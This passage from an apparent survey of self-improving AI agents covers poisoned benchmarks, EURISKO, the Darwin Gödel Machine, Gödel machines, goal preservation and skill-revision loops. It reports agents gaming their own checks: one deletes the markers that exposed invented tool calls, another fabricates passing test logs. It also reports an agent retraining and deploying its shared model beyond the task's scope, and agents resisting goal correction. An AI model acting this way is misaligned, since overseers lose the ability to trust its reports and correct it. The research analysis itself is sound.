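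*EVOMAL* (2026), which studies this kind of copying attack, proposes a stricter rule. Any skill the agent writes goes into quarantine, where no task can retrieve it, until a curator signs it with a cryptographic key. The paper proves that a harmful skill written by the agent then has almost no chance of reaching a later task, provided the agent can't obtain the key or trick the curator into signing. The second condition is hard to meet because unsafe skills often look like ordinary backup or maintenance procedures. The agent also can't use what it has learned until someone reviews it.

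### Poisoned benchmarks

An agent can also pick up harmful habits from the tests it uses to improve itself. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a flaw hidden in a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. Whenever someone used the compiler to compile a clean copy of its own source code, it put the flaw back. Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* whether something similar could happen to coding agents that write their own successors.

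The researchers tested three such agents: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Each agent tries a set of programming tasks, studies its results and changes its own tools or instructions. The researchers gave the agents a poisoned benchmark that they could pass only by leaving out a standard security check. Skipping the check was reasonable in the test environment but unsafe elsewhere. The researchers then gave the changed agents ten ordinary programming tasks, three times each.

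The agents turned a fix for one set of tests into a general practice. In seven of eleven runs with the poisoned benchmark, all 30 answers left out the check, compared with no answers in eight runs with a matching clean benchmark.

The four unsuccessful runs stopped at different points. With gpt-oss-120b as its base model, the Darwin Gödel Machine once wrote an unsafe tool but never used it, so the flaw stopped at the second gate. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it didn't write a tool that was unsafe by default. The other two agents did pick up the flaw with that model, which suggests that the harness matters as much as the model.

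The Darwin Gödel Machine was vulnerable only after Roesner and Kohno changed one of its prompts, which an outside attacker couldn't do. The original prompt instructs the agent to look for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. Its developers included this instruction to prevent overfitting to a benchmark, but it also hindered the attack. The other two agents have no such instruction, and the attack worked on them with their prompts unchanged.

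Once an agent had learned the flaw, further practice on clean tasks didn't remove it. Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated version of each agent and let it keep improving on other benchmarks. After the clean version of the original benchmark, 28 to 30 of 30 answers still left out the check. After a general secure-coding benchmark, to which they had added a task on this flaw, the count was 27 to 30. Only a benchmark written specifically against the flaw helped, and a defender would have to know what the flaw is to write one. That benchmark lowered the count to 8 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and to zero for the other two agents, but only Hyperagents deleted the unsafe instruction completely.

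Having models review the changes gave uneven protection. SICA's committee of model reviewers approved the unsafe instructions because they raised the score. The researchers added a reviewer told to veto security problems, but it approved the first unsafe change, reasoning that the change applied only to the tests. Half of the answers to ordinary tasks then left out the check. In the next round, the reviewer insisted on keeping the check, and all the answers were safe.

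Every task in these poisoned benchmarks centred on the same flaw, which gave the agents a strong reason to learn it. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few such tasks would have the same effect if an attacker hid them in a large, otherwise ordinary benchmark.

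## What changes when the agent can rewrite its own code, tests or model?

An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the code that scores it. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, ran into this problem in the early 1980s with EURISKO, a program that revised its own heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try a more general version of it". Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes how the program worked and several ways it went wrong.

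### EURISKO and the rule that credited itself

EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so one heuristic could examine, change or write another. Each heuristic had a worth score between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been, and the program tended to prefer heuristics with higher scores.

EURISKO could learn from a bad revision much as today's agents do. One of its heuristics, H12, applied only when several conditions all held. Because H12 had often succeeded, another heuristic generated a looser version that required only one of the conditions to hold. EURISKO considered the looser version much more often but found that it applied no more often. It deleted that version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each new rule only some of the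 time, recorded the results and eventually kept two of the rules.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat couldn't see what made it so good, so he watched it run. Whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, taking credit for other rules' discoveries. People still retell the story this way, and Lenat's own account supports them.

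EURISKO needed records of credit to decide which rules to use. Lenat's run log from March 1981 includes a task with a note crediting a heuristic named H7 (Lenat, 1981). The rule H59 corrupted these records. Adding a rule to prevent this wouldn't have been enough, because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. Lenat finally moved a small amount of code to a protected level that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

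Other changes were mistakes. Lenat let EURISKO edit its main control loop so that it could improve it, but its attempts always produced bugs. EURISKO also wrote a heuristic for deleting all machine-written heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first it deleted.

EURISKO also had a lot of help from Lenat, who went through its results about every 12 hours of running time, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. When its designs won a national war-game tournament in 1981, he gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program about 40%.

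### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) gives a coding agent similar access to its own program. It replaces the proof that the original Gödel machine required with a test on programming tasks.

The initial agent was simple. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The model's weights stayed fixed through each round of revision.

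1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. **Diagnose.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the benchmark's private tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement.
3. **Edit.** The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
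5. **Store.** Every new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working descendants. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n children that can edit code, its weight is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability of picking that agent. Suppose the archive holds one agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children, one that solves 40% and has none, and one that solves 20% and has none. Their weights are about 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the system picks them 24%, 65% and 11% of the time. It picks the best agent less often than the second-best because it has already tried several changes to the best one.

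Keeping weaker agents is useful because a change may help only after later changes build on it. Two of the versions that led to the best agent for SWE-bench scored lower than their parents. A rollback rule like MemSkill's would have discarded both.

After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%. Many of the changes were ordinary engineering, such as letting the agent view selected lines of a file, replace an exact piece of text, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them.

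Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed. The Polyglot figures here come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each edit builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

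Without the archive, the system barely improved on the agent it started with, because one poor edit could hold back all later versions. But using the archive takes a lot of time, because the system has to test many agents that don't turn out to be useful. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The changes carried over to other models unevenly. On SWE-bench, the final harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% without further revision. On Polyglot, the harness the system developed with o3-mini raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The researchers present both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the 1.2-point gain on Polyglot is weak support.

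These scores are now out of date. In May 2026, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench and described the benchmark as effectively saturated. Much of what the Darwin Gödel Machine had to discover, such as editing part of a file, is now standard in coding agents.

Successors to the 2025 system can change more of the process. That system couldn't edit its archive or its method of choosing parents, but HyperAgents can edit the part that produces its improvements. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that improves the diagnosis without running additional tasks. Other systems change the model itself. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside a neural network's training run. It looks for what the network is failing to learn, then changes the data, the training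 objective, the update rule or the network's architecture. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) studies models that edit their weights directly, including those of a damaged copy of themselves.

### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues also had the Darwin Gödel Machine work on a fault in its own behaviour. When its context grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text instead of running the tool. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, gives an example in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* of a fake log showing that all the tests had passed. The log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as tested.

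The researchers scored each version from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided inventing tool use and used real tools instead. Their check relied on markers that the agent's own code recorded whenever a tool ran, and they told the agent not to change these markers.

Two versions stood out over the 150 rounds. One made real but partial progress, scoring 1.67 after a series of edits that included removing invented results from the model's output. The other reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits because it had removed the markers the check used to detect the fault. The agent could still invent tool use. This is objective hacking, and an acceptance test based on the score would have chosen this version over the first.

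The obvious remedy is to put the measure where the agent can't reach it, as Lenat did. The experiment provides some support for this. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agent while it edited its code, because they had found that objective hacking was more common when the agent could see those functions.

But the functions were already hidden when the agent got its perfect score. Although the agent couldn't change the check, it could change the records that the check depended on. A safer design would have the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent runs) record every command, so that the agent couldn't edit those records either. The diagnosis step has a similar weakness, because o1 could read the benchmark's private tests when it proposed changes. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the logs and edits and found no solutions written to fit particular tests, but that safeguard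 depends on people inspecting the changes.

Sakana AI says the hack was easy to catch because the archive records every change. Such a record is worth keeping even if nobody expects cheating, because a score alone doesn't show why it rose. It becomes less useful as the number of edits grows, unless someone has time to read them.

Protecting the measure also doesn't fix flaws in it. EURISKO won its tournament without altering the game's rules. Under those rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat had no reason to object because he wanted to win the game, but the same kind of solution is a problem when the score stands for something else, as it did for the spreadsheet agent that wrote plain values instead of formulas. A protected test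 can also be harmful from the start if an attacker has poisoned the benchmark.

### Retraining a model during routine maintenance

An agent may change a model even if nobody has set up a self-improvement loop. In September 2026, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from the AI security company Irregular, reported experiments in which a coding agent retrained and replaced a model during ordinary software maintenance.

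The experiments used an open-weights model, which an organisation can download, run and retrain on its own computers. One instance powered the coding agent, and another powered an application that translated plain English into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented. Both instances loaded the same set of weights. At first, the application got none of the held-out queries right.

Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The request didn't mention training or replacing the model. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, training tools and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model. It identified the model it shared with the application as the source of the errors, trained that model further and deployed the result. The application and future instances of the coding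 agent then ran on the retrained model.

The agent wasn't necessarily disobedient, because Irregular had asked for an outcome without limiting the method, and training is a normal way to teach a model a new language. But an agent that treats permission to fix one application as permission to retrain its model can change every service that shares that model.

The environment strongly affected what the agents chose to do. They were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. They were less reliable at carrying out the full update, so counting proposals would overstate how often an agent succeeded in replacing the model.

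Irregular also demonstrated two side effects of retraining. A model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's training removed a refusal the model had learned. Each change affected every application and coding agent that used the shared weights.

Weights are much harder to review than skills, because a person can't read them to find what a round of training changed. Tests on kelp queries would show whether the repair had worked, but could easily miss that the model had stopped refusing something it used to refuse. If a coding agent then investigated the problem, it would be running on the altered model too.

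The set-up gave the agent everything it needed to replace its own model. Many agents lack this access, especially those that reach their model through another company's paid interface. The experiments are therefore a warning about a particular arrangement, though it is common enough among organisations that run a single capable model for several purposes.

Irregular recommends controls on whether changing the model is within the scope of the task, and on how someone evaluates and approves the new model before it goes into service. For example, an agent could have permission to train an experimental copy but not to deploy it. If the coding agent and the application also used separate copies of the weights, and the agent could write only to the application's copy, a repair to the application would not change the agent. But separate models may need more hardware, and broad testing of a retrained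 model delays a repair that may concern only one application.

### Do the improvements compound?

An agent can keep getting better at its work without getting better at improving itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counts an agent as self-evolving if it keeps updates that improve its later coding. To show that the agent has also become better at improving itself, researchers would have to give its old and new versions the same starting point and budget, then compare the agents each one produces.

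A simple example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the first round of revision adds 10 points to a score, and each later round adds 80% as much as the round before. The total gain approaches

10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points

and never goes beyond that. Every round produces a better agent, but progress slows down. For progress to speed up, each round would have to add more than the last, for instance because the agent had become better at finding useful changes.

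When the improver is fixed, gains usually slow over time. In the 42 loops that Liu and colleagues ran, most of the new best scores came in the first four rounds. Benchmarks also make acceleration hard to see. An agent that already solves 94% of tasks can gain at most six more percentage points, however good it has become at improving itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that later agents were better at changing their own code as well as at fixing other people's bugs. The best result on SWE-bench was 50.0% when each agent edited itself, compared with 39.0% when the original agent made every edit. A larger share of the new agents could also still edit code, about 51% compared with 33%.

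The evidence is limited, however. On Polyglot, the full system solved five more tasks out of 50 than the version with a fixed editor. The system without an archive also let agents edit themselves, but it produced working agents only 33% of the time and made little progress. Self-editing therefore helped when combined with a good search method, which people had designed.

*Predict Before You Modify* (Zhao, 2026) extends HyperAgents with a model that predicts which tasks a proposed change will help the agent solve. The system can revise the proposal before testing it. After the test, it compares the prediction with the result and uses the difference to improve the predictor. In four fields, including programming and the grading of Olympiad mathematics, the system outperformed HyperAgents, with average performance over the generations up to 46% higher.

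The advantage persisted when both systems had the same token budget for revision and testing. The predictions also became more accurate over time, and what the predictor had learned helped in a new field. These results are stronger evidence of a better improver than a rising task score would be, because they come from measuring the improvement process and testing it in a new field, but they don't show that the process keeps speeding up.

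Part of a measured gain may also not carry over to other tasks, leaving later rounds with less to build on than the scores suggest. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) tries to prevent this when revising harnesses by limiting how many edits a proposal can combine, rejecting changes that look specific to the benchmark and removing those that add too little. Even so, the gains reached 14.1 points on the tasks used for revision but at most 4.7 points on five other benchmarks.

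Mistakes can also build up. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed coding agents through 100 sequences of three changes to real Python projects. The agents attempted each later change twice, starting once from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier work. The task was harder when they started from their own work, mainly because they had left some tests failing, not because their code was harder to maintain. They were working on other people's software, but an agent that edits its own harness could inherit its earlier failures in the same way. The study recommends treating earlier tests as part of every change, which means running more tests as the software grows.

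The evidence so far doesn't support the claim that self-improvement reliably accelerates. Wen reaches the same conclusion in a survey of the field, and identifies the main constraints as the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and independent validation.

Acceleration might be more likely if agents could improve the training of their own base models, since a better model could help with every step of the loop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's research organisation already logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. An agent can spend a workday on an experiment that leads nowhere, so this figure measures effort rather than progress. The article also names computing power and tasks that are hard to automate as possible limits.

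Those tasks can hold back the whole process even if agents become very fast at everything else. If agents do 80% of the work ten times faster and the remaining 20% takes as long as before, the whole job goes

1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 10) ≈ 3.6

times faster. With instant agents, the figure would rise only to five. To go beyond that, the agents would have to speed up the remaining 20% as well, which may include choosing the research question and deciding whether a result is real.

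## When would a change to oneself be justified in theory?

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after a theoretical design with a much stricter condition for change than any acceptance test in use. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility under its current utility function.

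### A proof before every change

The machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can use any ordinary learning method, while the other searches for proofs. In the usual version, utility is the total reward r that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

E is an average over the ways the environment might respond, weighted by their probability.

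The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it may take for granted. They describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the possible behaviour of the environment, the rules of probability, the machine's own initial code and the utility function. The searcher generates possible rewrites and looks for a proof that

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the current program)

If it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

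Keeping the current program includes letting it search for something better. Suppose the machine's expected total reward is 100 if it never changes, 110 if it adopts the rewrite it has just found, and 115 if it searches for another day and then switches. Switching now is better than never changing but worse than waiting, so if the axioms are accurate, the machine can't prove that it should switch now, and it keeps searching. The proof also has to account for the rewrites that the new version would make later, so a change that helped at first but led to worse changes wouldn't qualify.

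The machine doesn't have to calculate either side exactly. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the total reward.

But the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind leaves some true statements about arithmetic unprovable, so the machine would miss some good rewrites even with unlimited computing power. With limited time, it would miss many more. Schmidhuber notes that in some specially constructed environments it could never prove any change useful.

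A language agent can't supply the axioms such a proof needs. Proving that a new note-taking rule would help the assistant that loses dates requires a formal description of what the user will say and ask in the coming months, an exact definition of a good answer, and an account of how the base model will respond to the rule. That response could in principle be computed from the weights, but the proof would have to cover a huge range of conversations, and many agents don't have access to the weights. A better theorem prover wouldn't solve this, because the agent mainly lacks true premises to reason from.

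### What a benchmark leaves out

Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm relies on experience instead. It occasionally reviews a learner's changes to itself and undoes those that haven't led to faster reward over the learner's life so far. MemSkill's rollback rule is similar but uses only rewards from the latest training cycle. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory because measuring past usefulness doesn't necessarily favour the best change.

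A benchmark score shows much less than the proof would. It averages over a sample of tasks rather than the agent's whole future, and it normally compares a revision with the current version, not with what further searching might find. It also gives no direct evidence about how the revision will affect later revisions, and a worthless revision can pass by luck. Some of these limits are unavoidable, because measuring a behaviour's effect over an agent's whole life would take that whole life, so the agent could test only one behaviour.

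A loop that tests changes on a benchmark can keep improvements that nobody knows how to prove, including every rule that MemSkill and SkillOpt have learned.

If the standard for judging a change is bad, neither a proof nor a benchmark will correct it. A Gödel machine rewarded by customer ratings might prove that it should issue refunds the shop doesn't owe. Schmidhuber describes a similar case in which the machine is rewarded for repeating one simple action as quickly as possible. It might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because running that software takes time away from the action.

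### Three ways to value a change of goal

A Gödel machine can change its utility function, provided the new one is better by the old one's standard. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined why that condition matters. In their model, one part of each action affects the world and the other sets the agent's next utility function, which gives each outcome a score from 0 to 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, with later ones given less weight by a discount factor γ. A second version of the model lets the agent change how it chooses actions instead of changing its utility function.

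Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores future outcomes by the goal it will have then.
- An ignorant agent scores them by its current goal but assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent scores them by its current goal and predicts how its changed self will choose.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing commands. A bug in the program lets the agent type a command that replaces its goal with one that scores every outcome as 1.

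Suppose the agent's current goal gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and the agent wins 60% of its games. If it changes its goal, it will have no reason to play well and will win only 10%. With γ = 0.9, an endless series of games has a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Changes it |
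| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | Keeps it |

The change lowers the true value from 6 to 1, measured by the goal the designers chose. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse it. The hedonistic agent makes the change because it will be fully satisfied afterwards, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its new goal and is hard to stop. The ignorant agent sees no difference, so it might make the change by accident.

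Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of each result. For the realistic agent, the proof assumes that the agent starts with the best possible way of pursuing its goal and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its scores depend on which changes it has made to itself. The result also covers only changes to the agent, so it doesn't rule out altering the chess program to report a win after every game. The Darwin Gödel Machine interfered with the evidence in this way when it removed the markers that revealed invented tool use.

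The most demanding assumption is that the agent knows what each change will do. Suppose it finds a new way to choose moves and predicts that it will win 65% of its games with it, but the true figure is 40%. The agent makes the change because 6.5 is more than 6, but the change is really worth 4. The agent harms itself despite using the right goal, because its forecast was wrong.

Such forecasts are hard for any agent that is part of the world it is predicting. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world, and that the agent has to reason about itself as one more physical part. It generally can't predict what a change will do by running a complete simulation of the world, including itself.

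An agent that edits only its skills can measure some effects of a change instead of predicting them all. SkillOpt's validation test scores the changed behaviour by the current standard, as a realistic agent would, but only on a sample of tasks. ReasoningBank is closer to an ignorant agent because it stores each lesson without estimating how the lesson will change later behaviour.

The hedonistic mistake could also occur in a skill loop if the judge and the agent share a skill library. Suppose a new skill counts a reply as a success whenever the customer is pleased. The skill would change both the agent's work and how it is graded, so the score could rise even if the work got worse by the original standard. Keeping the skill library out of the judge's prompt would prevent this.

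### Trusting a successor

It is even harder for an agent to predict its changed self if that self will reason faster or know more. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simplified version of this problem, in which each agent builds a successor with much the same design. They called these "tiling agents" because the design repeats like tiles.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't check every action in advance, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will meet. It would need a general argument:

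1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The second step causes the trouble because the successor reasons from the same axioms, so the agent would have to prove that its own proofs are always correct. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, if a formal system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. An agent that could prove the second step for every statement could therefore prove any statement, true or false, including "wiping the disk is safe", and its proofs would no longer protect anyone.

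The agent can avoid this by building a successor with weaker axioms, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But each successor has to be weaker than the last, so an agent needs a different solution to improve itself indefinitely. For example, an agent with four levels of axioms could build one with three, which could build one with two, and the chain would soon end.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, treated this as part of a larger problem. Its research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has a section on Vingean reflection, which is reasoning about an agent whose exact decisions one can't predict, usually because it is more capable. The obstacle may also limit the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's theorem shows that any rewrite the machine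 proves useful is the best choice, assuming its axioms are consistent. But the machine may be able to prove very little about a new version that also relies on proofs from those axioms.

An agent can avoid having to prove that all its successor's reasoning is sound by using a fixed checker to examine each proposed change separately, but then it can't improve the checker. Alternatively, it can settle for a high probability that the successor is right, much as people trust a colleague without proving that the colleague never makes mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much the logical obstacle matters for agents that reason this way.

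For a loop that edits only skills, the difficulty is mostly practical. The same base model reads the old and new instructions, and people can choose the acceptance test without requiring the agent to prove anything. The model may still approve its own mistakes, but that risk doesn't depend on Löb's theorem.

### Can an isolated group of agents stay safe?

A newer argument concerns groups of agents that learn from one another. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (February 2026), named after a social network for AI agents, Wang, Li and colleagues argue that such a group can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from outside correction, and unchanging safety.

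In the formal model, safety is an ideal distribution π*, which gives every possible output the probability it should have by human standards. The agents' state after round t is Θₜ. In each round the agents produce data, and their next state depends only on that data. Complete isolation means that, given Θₜ, π* has no further influence on Θₜ₊₁.

The information-loss step follows from a standard result called the data processing inequality:

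I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality is rather like copying a photograph from earlier copies, without access to the original. Each new copy can lose detail but can't regain detail that the last one had lost. Because the sign is "less than or equal to", the inequality shows only that isolated agents can't gain information about the human standard. They don't necessarily lose any, just as a perfect copy of a photograph would lose no detail.

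To argue that they do lose it, Wang and colleagues turn to rare behaviour. If a safe behaviour has probability p, the chance that it never appears in N samples is

(1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a particular kind of refusal. In a round of 1,000 samples, the chance that none contains it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, training on those samples would do nothing to maintain the refusal. With 10,000 samples, the chance falls to about 0.005%.

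The argument then assumes that a behaviour tends to become less likely when neither it nor anything similar appears in the data. If its probability fell by 10% in each such round, 35% of the original probability would remain after ten rounds. The assumption is plausible for a model whose weights are changing, but it does not follow from the data processing inequality. The paper's formal conclusion is therefore that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards worse safety, although the abstract calls lasting safety impossible.

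The measure of safety also counts some harmless changes as losses. Wang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agents' distribution Pₜ is from the ideal one:

D = Σ π*(z) ln[π*(z) / Pₜ(z)]

Suppose there are two equally good ways to decline a dangerous request, each with an ideal probability of 50%. If the agents come to use one of them 90% of the time, D rises from 0 to

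0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51

The agents have become more repetitive, but they still decline every request.

### Twenty rounds without outside correction

Wang and colleagues also ran two systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In the first, one model wrote questions, another answered them, and both trained on the results. In the second, agents discussed topics and saved summaries to memory. After each round, the researchers tested the agents on 817 questions that measure truthfulness and on 50 harmful requests, using an attack designed to overcome refusals.

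Both systems got worse on both tests. With training, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. With memory, resistance to the attack fell more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because agents repeated one another's mistakes in their summaries.

These results fit the theory, but they don't show that isolation caused the decline. Neither system had a matching version that received outside correction, so the decline might have happened even with correction. The attack was also already working well before any self-evolution, with a starting score of 3.6. A steady fall over 20 rounds with one small model doesn't establish that every isolated system must decline.

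The evidence from Moltbook is weaker. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined in and wrote doctrine for it. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shared hallucination, but it could equally be role-play. A few selected conversations also don't show how often agents on the site lose touch with the facts.

### Open loops and fixed models

Most agents in use aren't isolated. They receive ratings from users, error messages from programs and grades from benchmarks. But the argument still applies if this feedback contains no information about safety. Some of the agents in *TAME* became less trustworthy even though they received accurate grades on ordinary tasks. A loop that receives outside correction on its tasks can therefore still be effectively closed with respect to safety.

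A fixed base model limits the loss in a different way. Let W be the model's weights and Sₜ the skill library after t rounds. The agent's state contains both, so

I(π*; W, Sₜ) ≥ I(π*; W)

An agent that edits only its skills leaves its weights unchanged. Whatever the weights contain about human standards is still there after a thousand revisions, so the agent can't lose all of it. A saved copy of the original model would give the same protection to a system that retrains its weights.

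Retaining information doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it. SE-Agent, for example, came to refuse far fewer malicious requests although its weights stayed fixed. Because the weights didn't change, once someone notices the problem, people should be able to bring back the original behaviour by removing the learned text and restoring the rest of the set-up.

Wang and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy but don't test them: an outside filter on new data, regular comparison with the original model and rollback when the agents drift, more varied data, and the removal of old or unsafe memories. The filter could be a fixed set of rules, which would need no new information from people once they had installed it. A system that includes such a filter could therefore be isolated and still keep part of the human standard, so the supposed impossibility depends partly on whether the filter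 counts as inside or outside the system. However, fixed rules may fail in situations that their writers didn't foresee, and an agent that keeps gaining new abilities will meet more of those situations.

### When the goal is wrong

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent protects its current goal even if the designers specified it wrongly. Suppose they wanted the chess agent to teach beginners, which means letting its pupils win more often, but told it only to win. They now offer to correct the goal, and the corrected agent would win 30% of its games. The correction is worth 3 by the agent's current goal and staying the same is worth 6, so the agent resists, by the same calculation that led it to reject the harmful command.

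Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. The realistic agent makes this argument precise. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent designed to change its goal as it learns what people want may therefore prefer to turn itself into one that stops learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score in the short term.

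A skill loop can preserve a bad goal even if the agent doesn't resist changing it. If the acceptance test rewards customer satisfaction, it will keep rejecting revisions that make the agent more honest but less popular. People can correct this by changing the test, as long as the agent can't edit it and doesn't try to influence their changes.

There is some early evidence that a language model can think about protecting its goals from training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes transcripts of ordinary behavioural tests. In these, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might train future models on its outputs, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. The tests did not mention training or future models. Højmark and Newman's best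 guess is that the habit grew out of the model's reasoning about how to earn reward during reinforcement learning.

In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals. The evidence is modest, since the reasoning was occasional and the transcripts don't show that it changed any later model. The examples also concern training, not skill libraries. A model that writes its own skills could pass on a goal more directly, but people could read what it wrote.

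## Who approves a change once the agent is in use?

People can read a revised skill, but many systems don't require anyone to do so before the agent starts using it. Revisions are also harder to test on real work than on a benchmark. A customer who asks for a poster doesn't supply a correct one to compare against, so the loop needs another way to measure whether the revised skill is better.

### Old and new skills on the same request

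Designer-RSI revises the skills of a graphic-design agent at Adobe. The agent has more than 230 tools for editing photos, drawing and laying out pages, and its library started with 76 skills that a model wrote from product help pages. In each of five rounds, Du and colleagues ran the agent on about 300 briefs. Some came from past user requests, and a model wrote the others as variations.

A model grades each design. It splits the brief into 3 to 10 requirements and gives each one 1 point if the design meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The average is the design's completeness. The model also rates the design's appearance out of 10, and the two combine as

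s = 0.7 × completeness + 0.3 × (appearance / 10)

Suppose a concert poster has the right date and venue, a title that is only partly legible, and no photo of the band. Its completeness is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. With an appearance rating of 5, its score s is about 0.59, just under the pass mark of 0.6. Designer-RSI then records a failure against every skill it retrieved for the poster, and a skill with two failures is queued for revision. If three tasks need something that no skill covers, a model drafts a new skill.

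These grades change when the model grades the same image again, so Designer-RSI uses them only to choose what to work on, not to accept a change. To test a revised skill, it takes four old briefs on which the agent used the skill, two successes and two failures, and has the agent work on each with the old version and the new one. Both versions get the same stock photos, since a better photo could decide the result. A model judge compares the designs in both orders, in case it favors whichever comes first. Designer-RSI keeps the revision only if it clearly wins on at least one brief and loses on none. It tests a new skill in a similar way, against the agent working with no skills.

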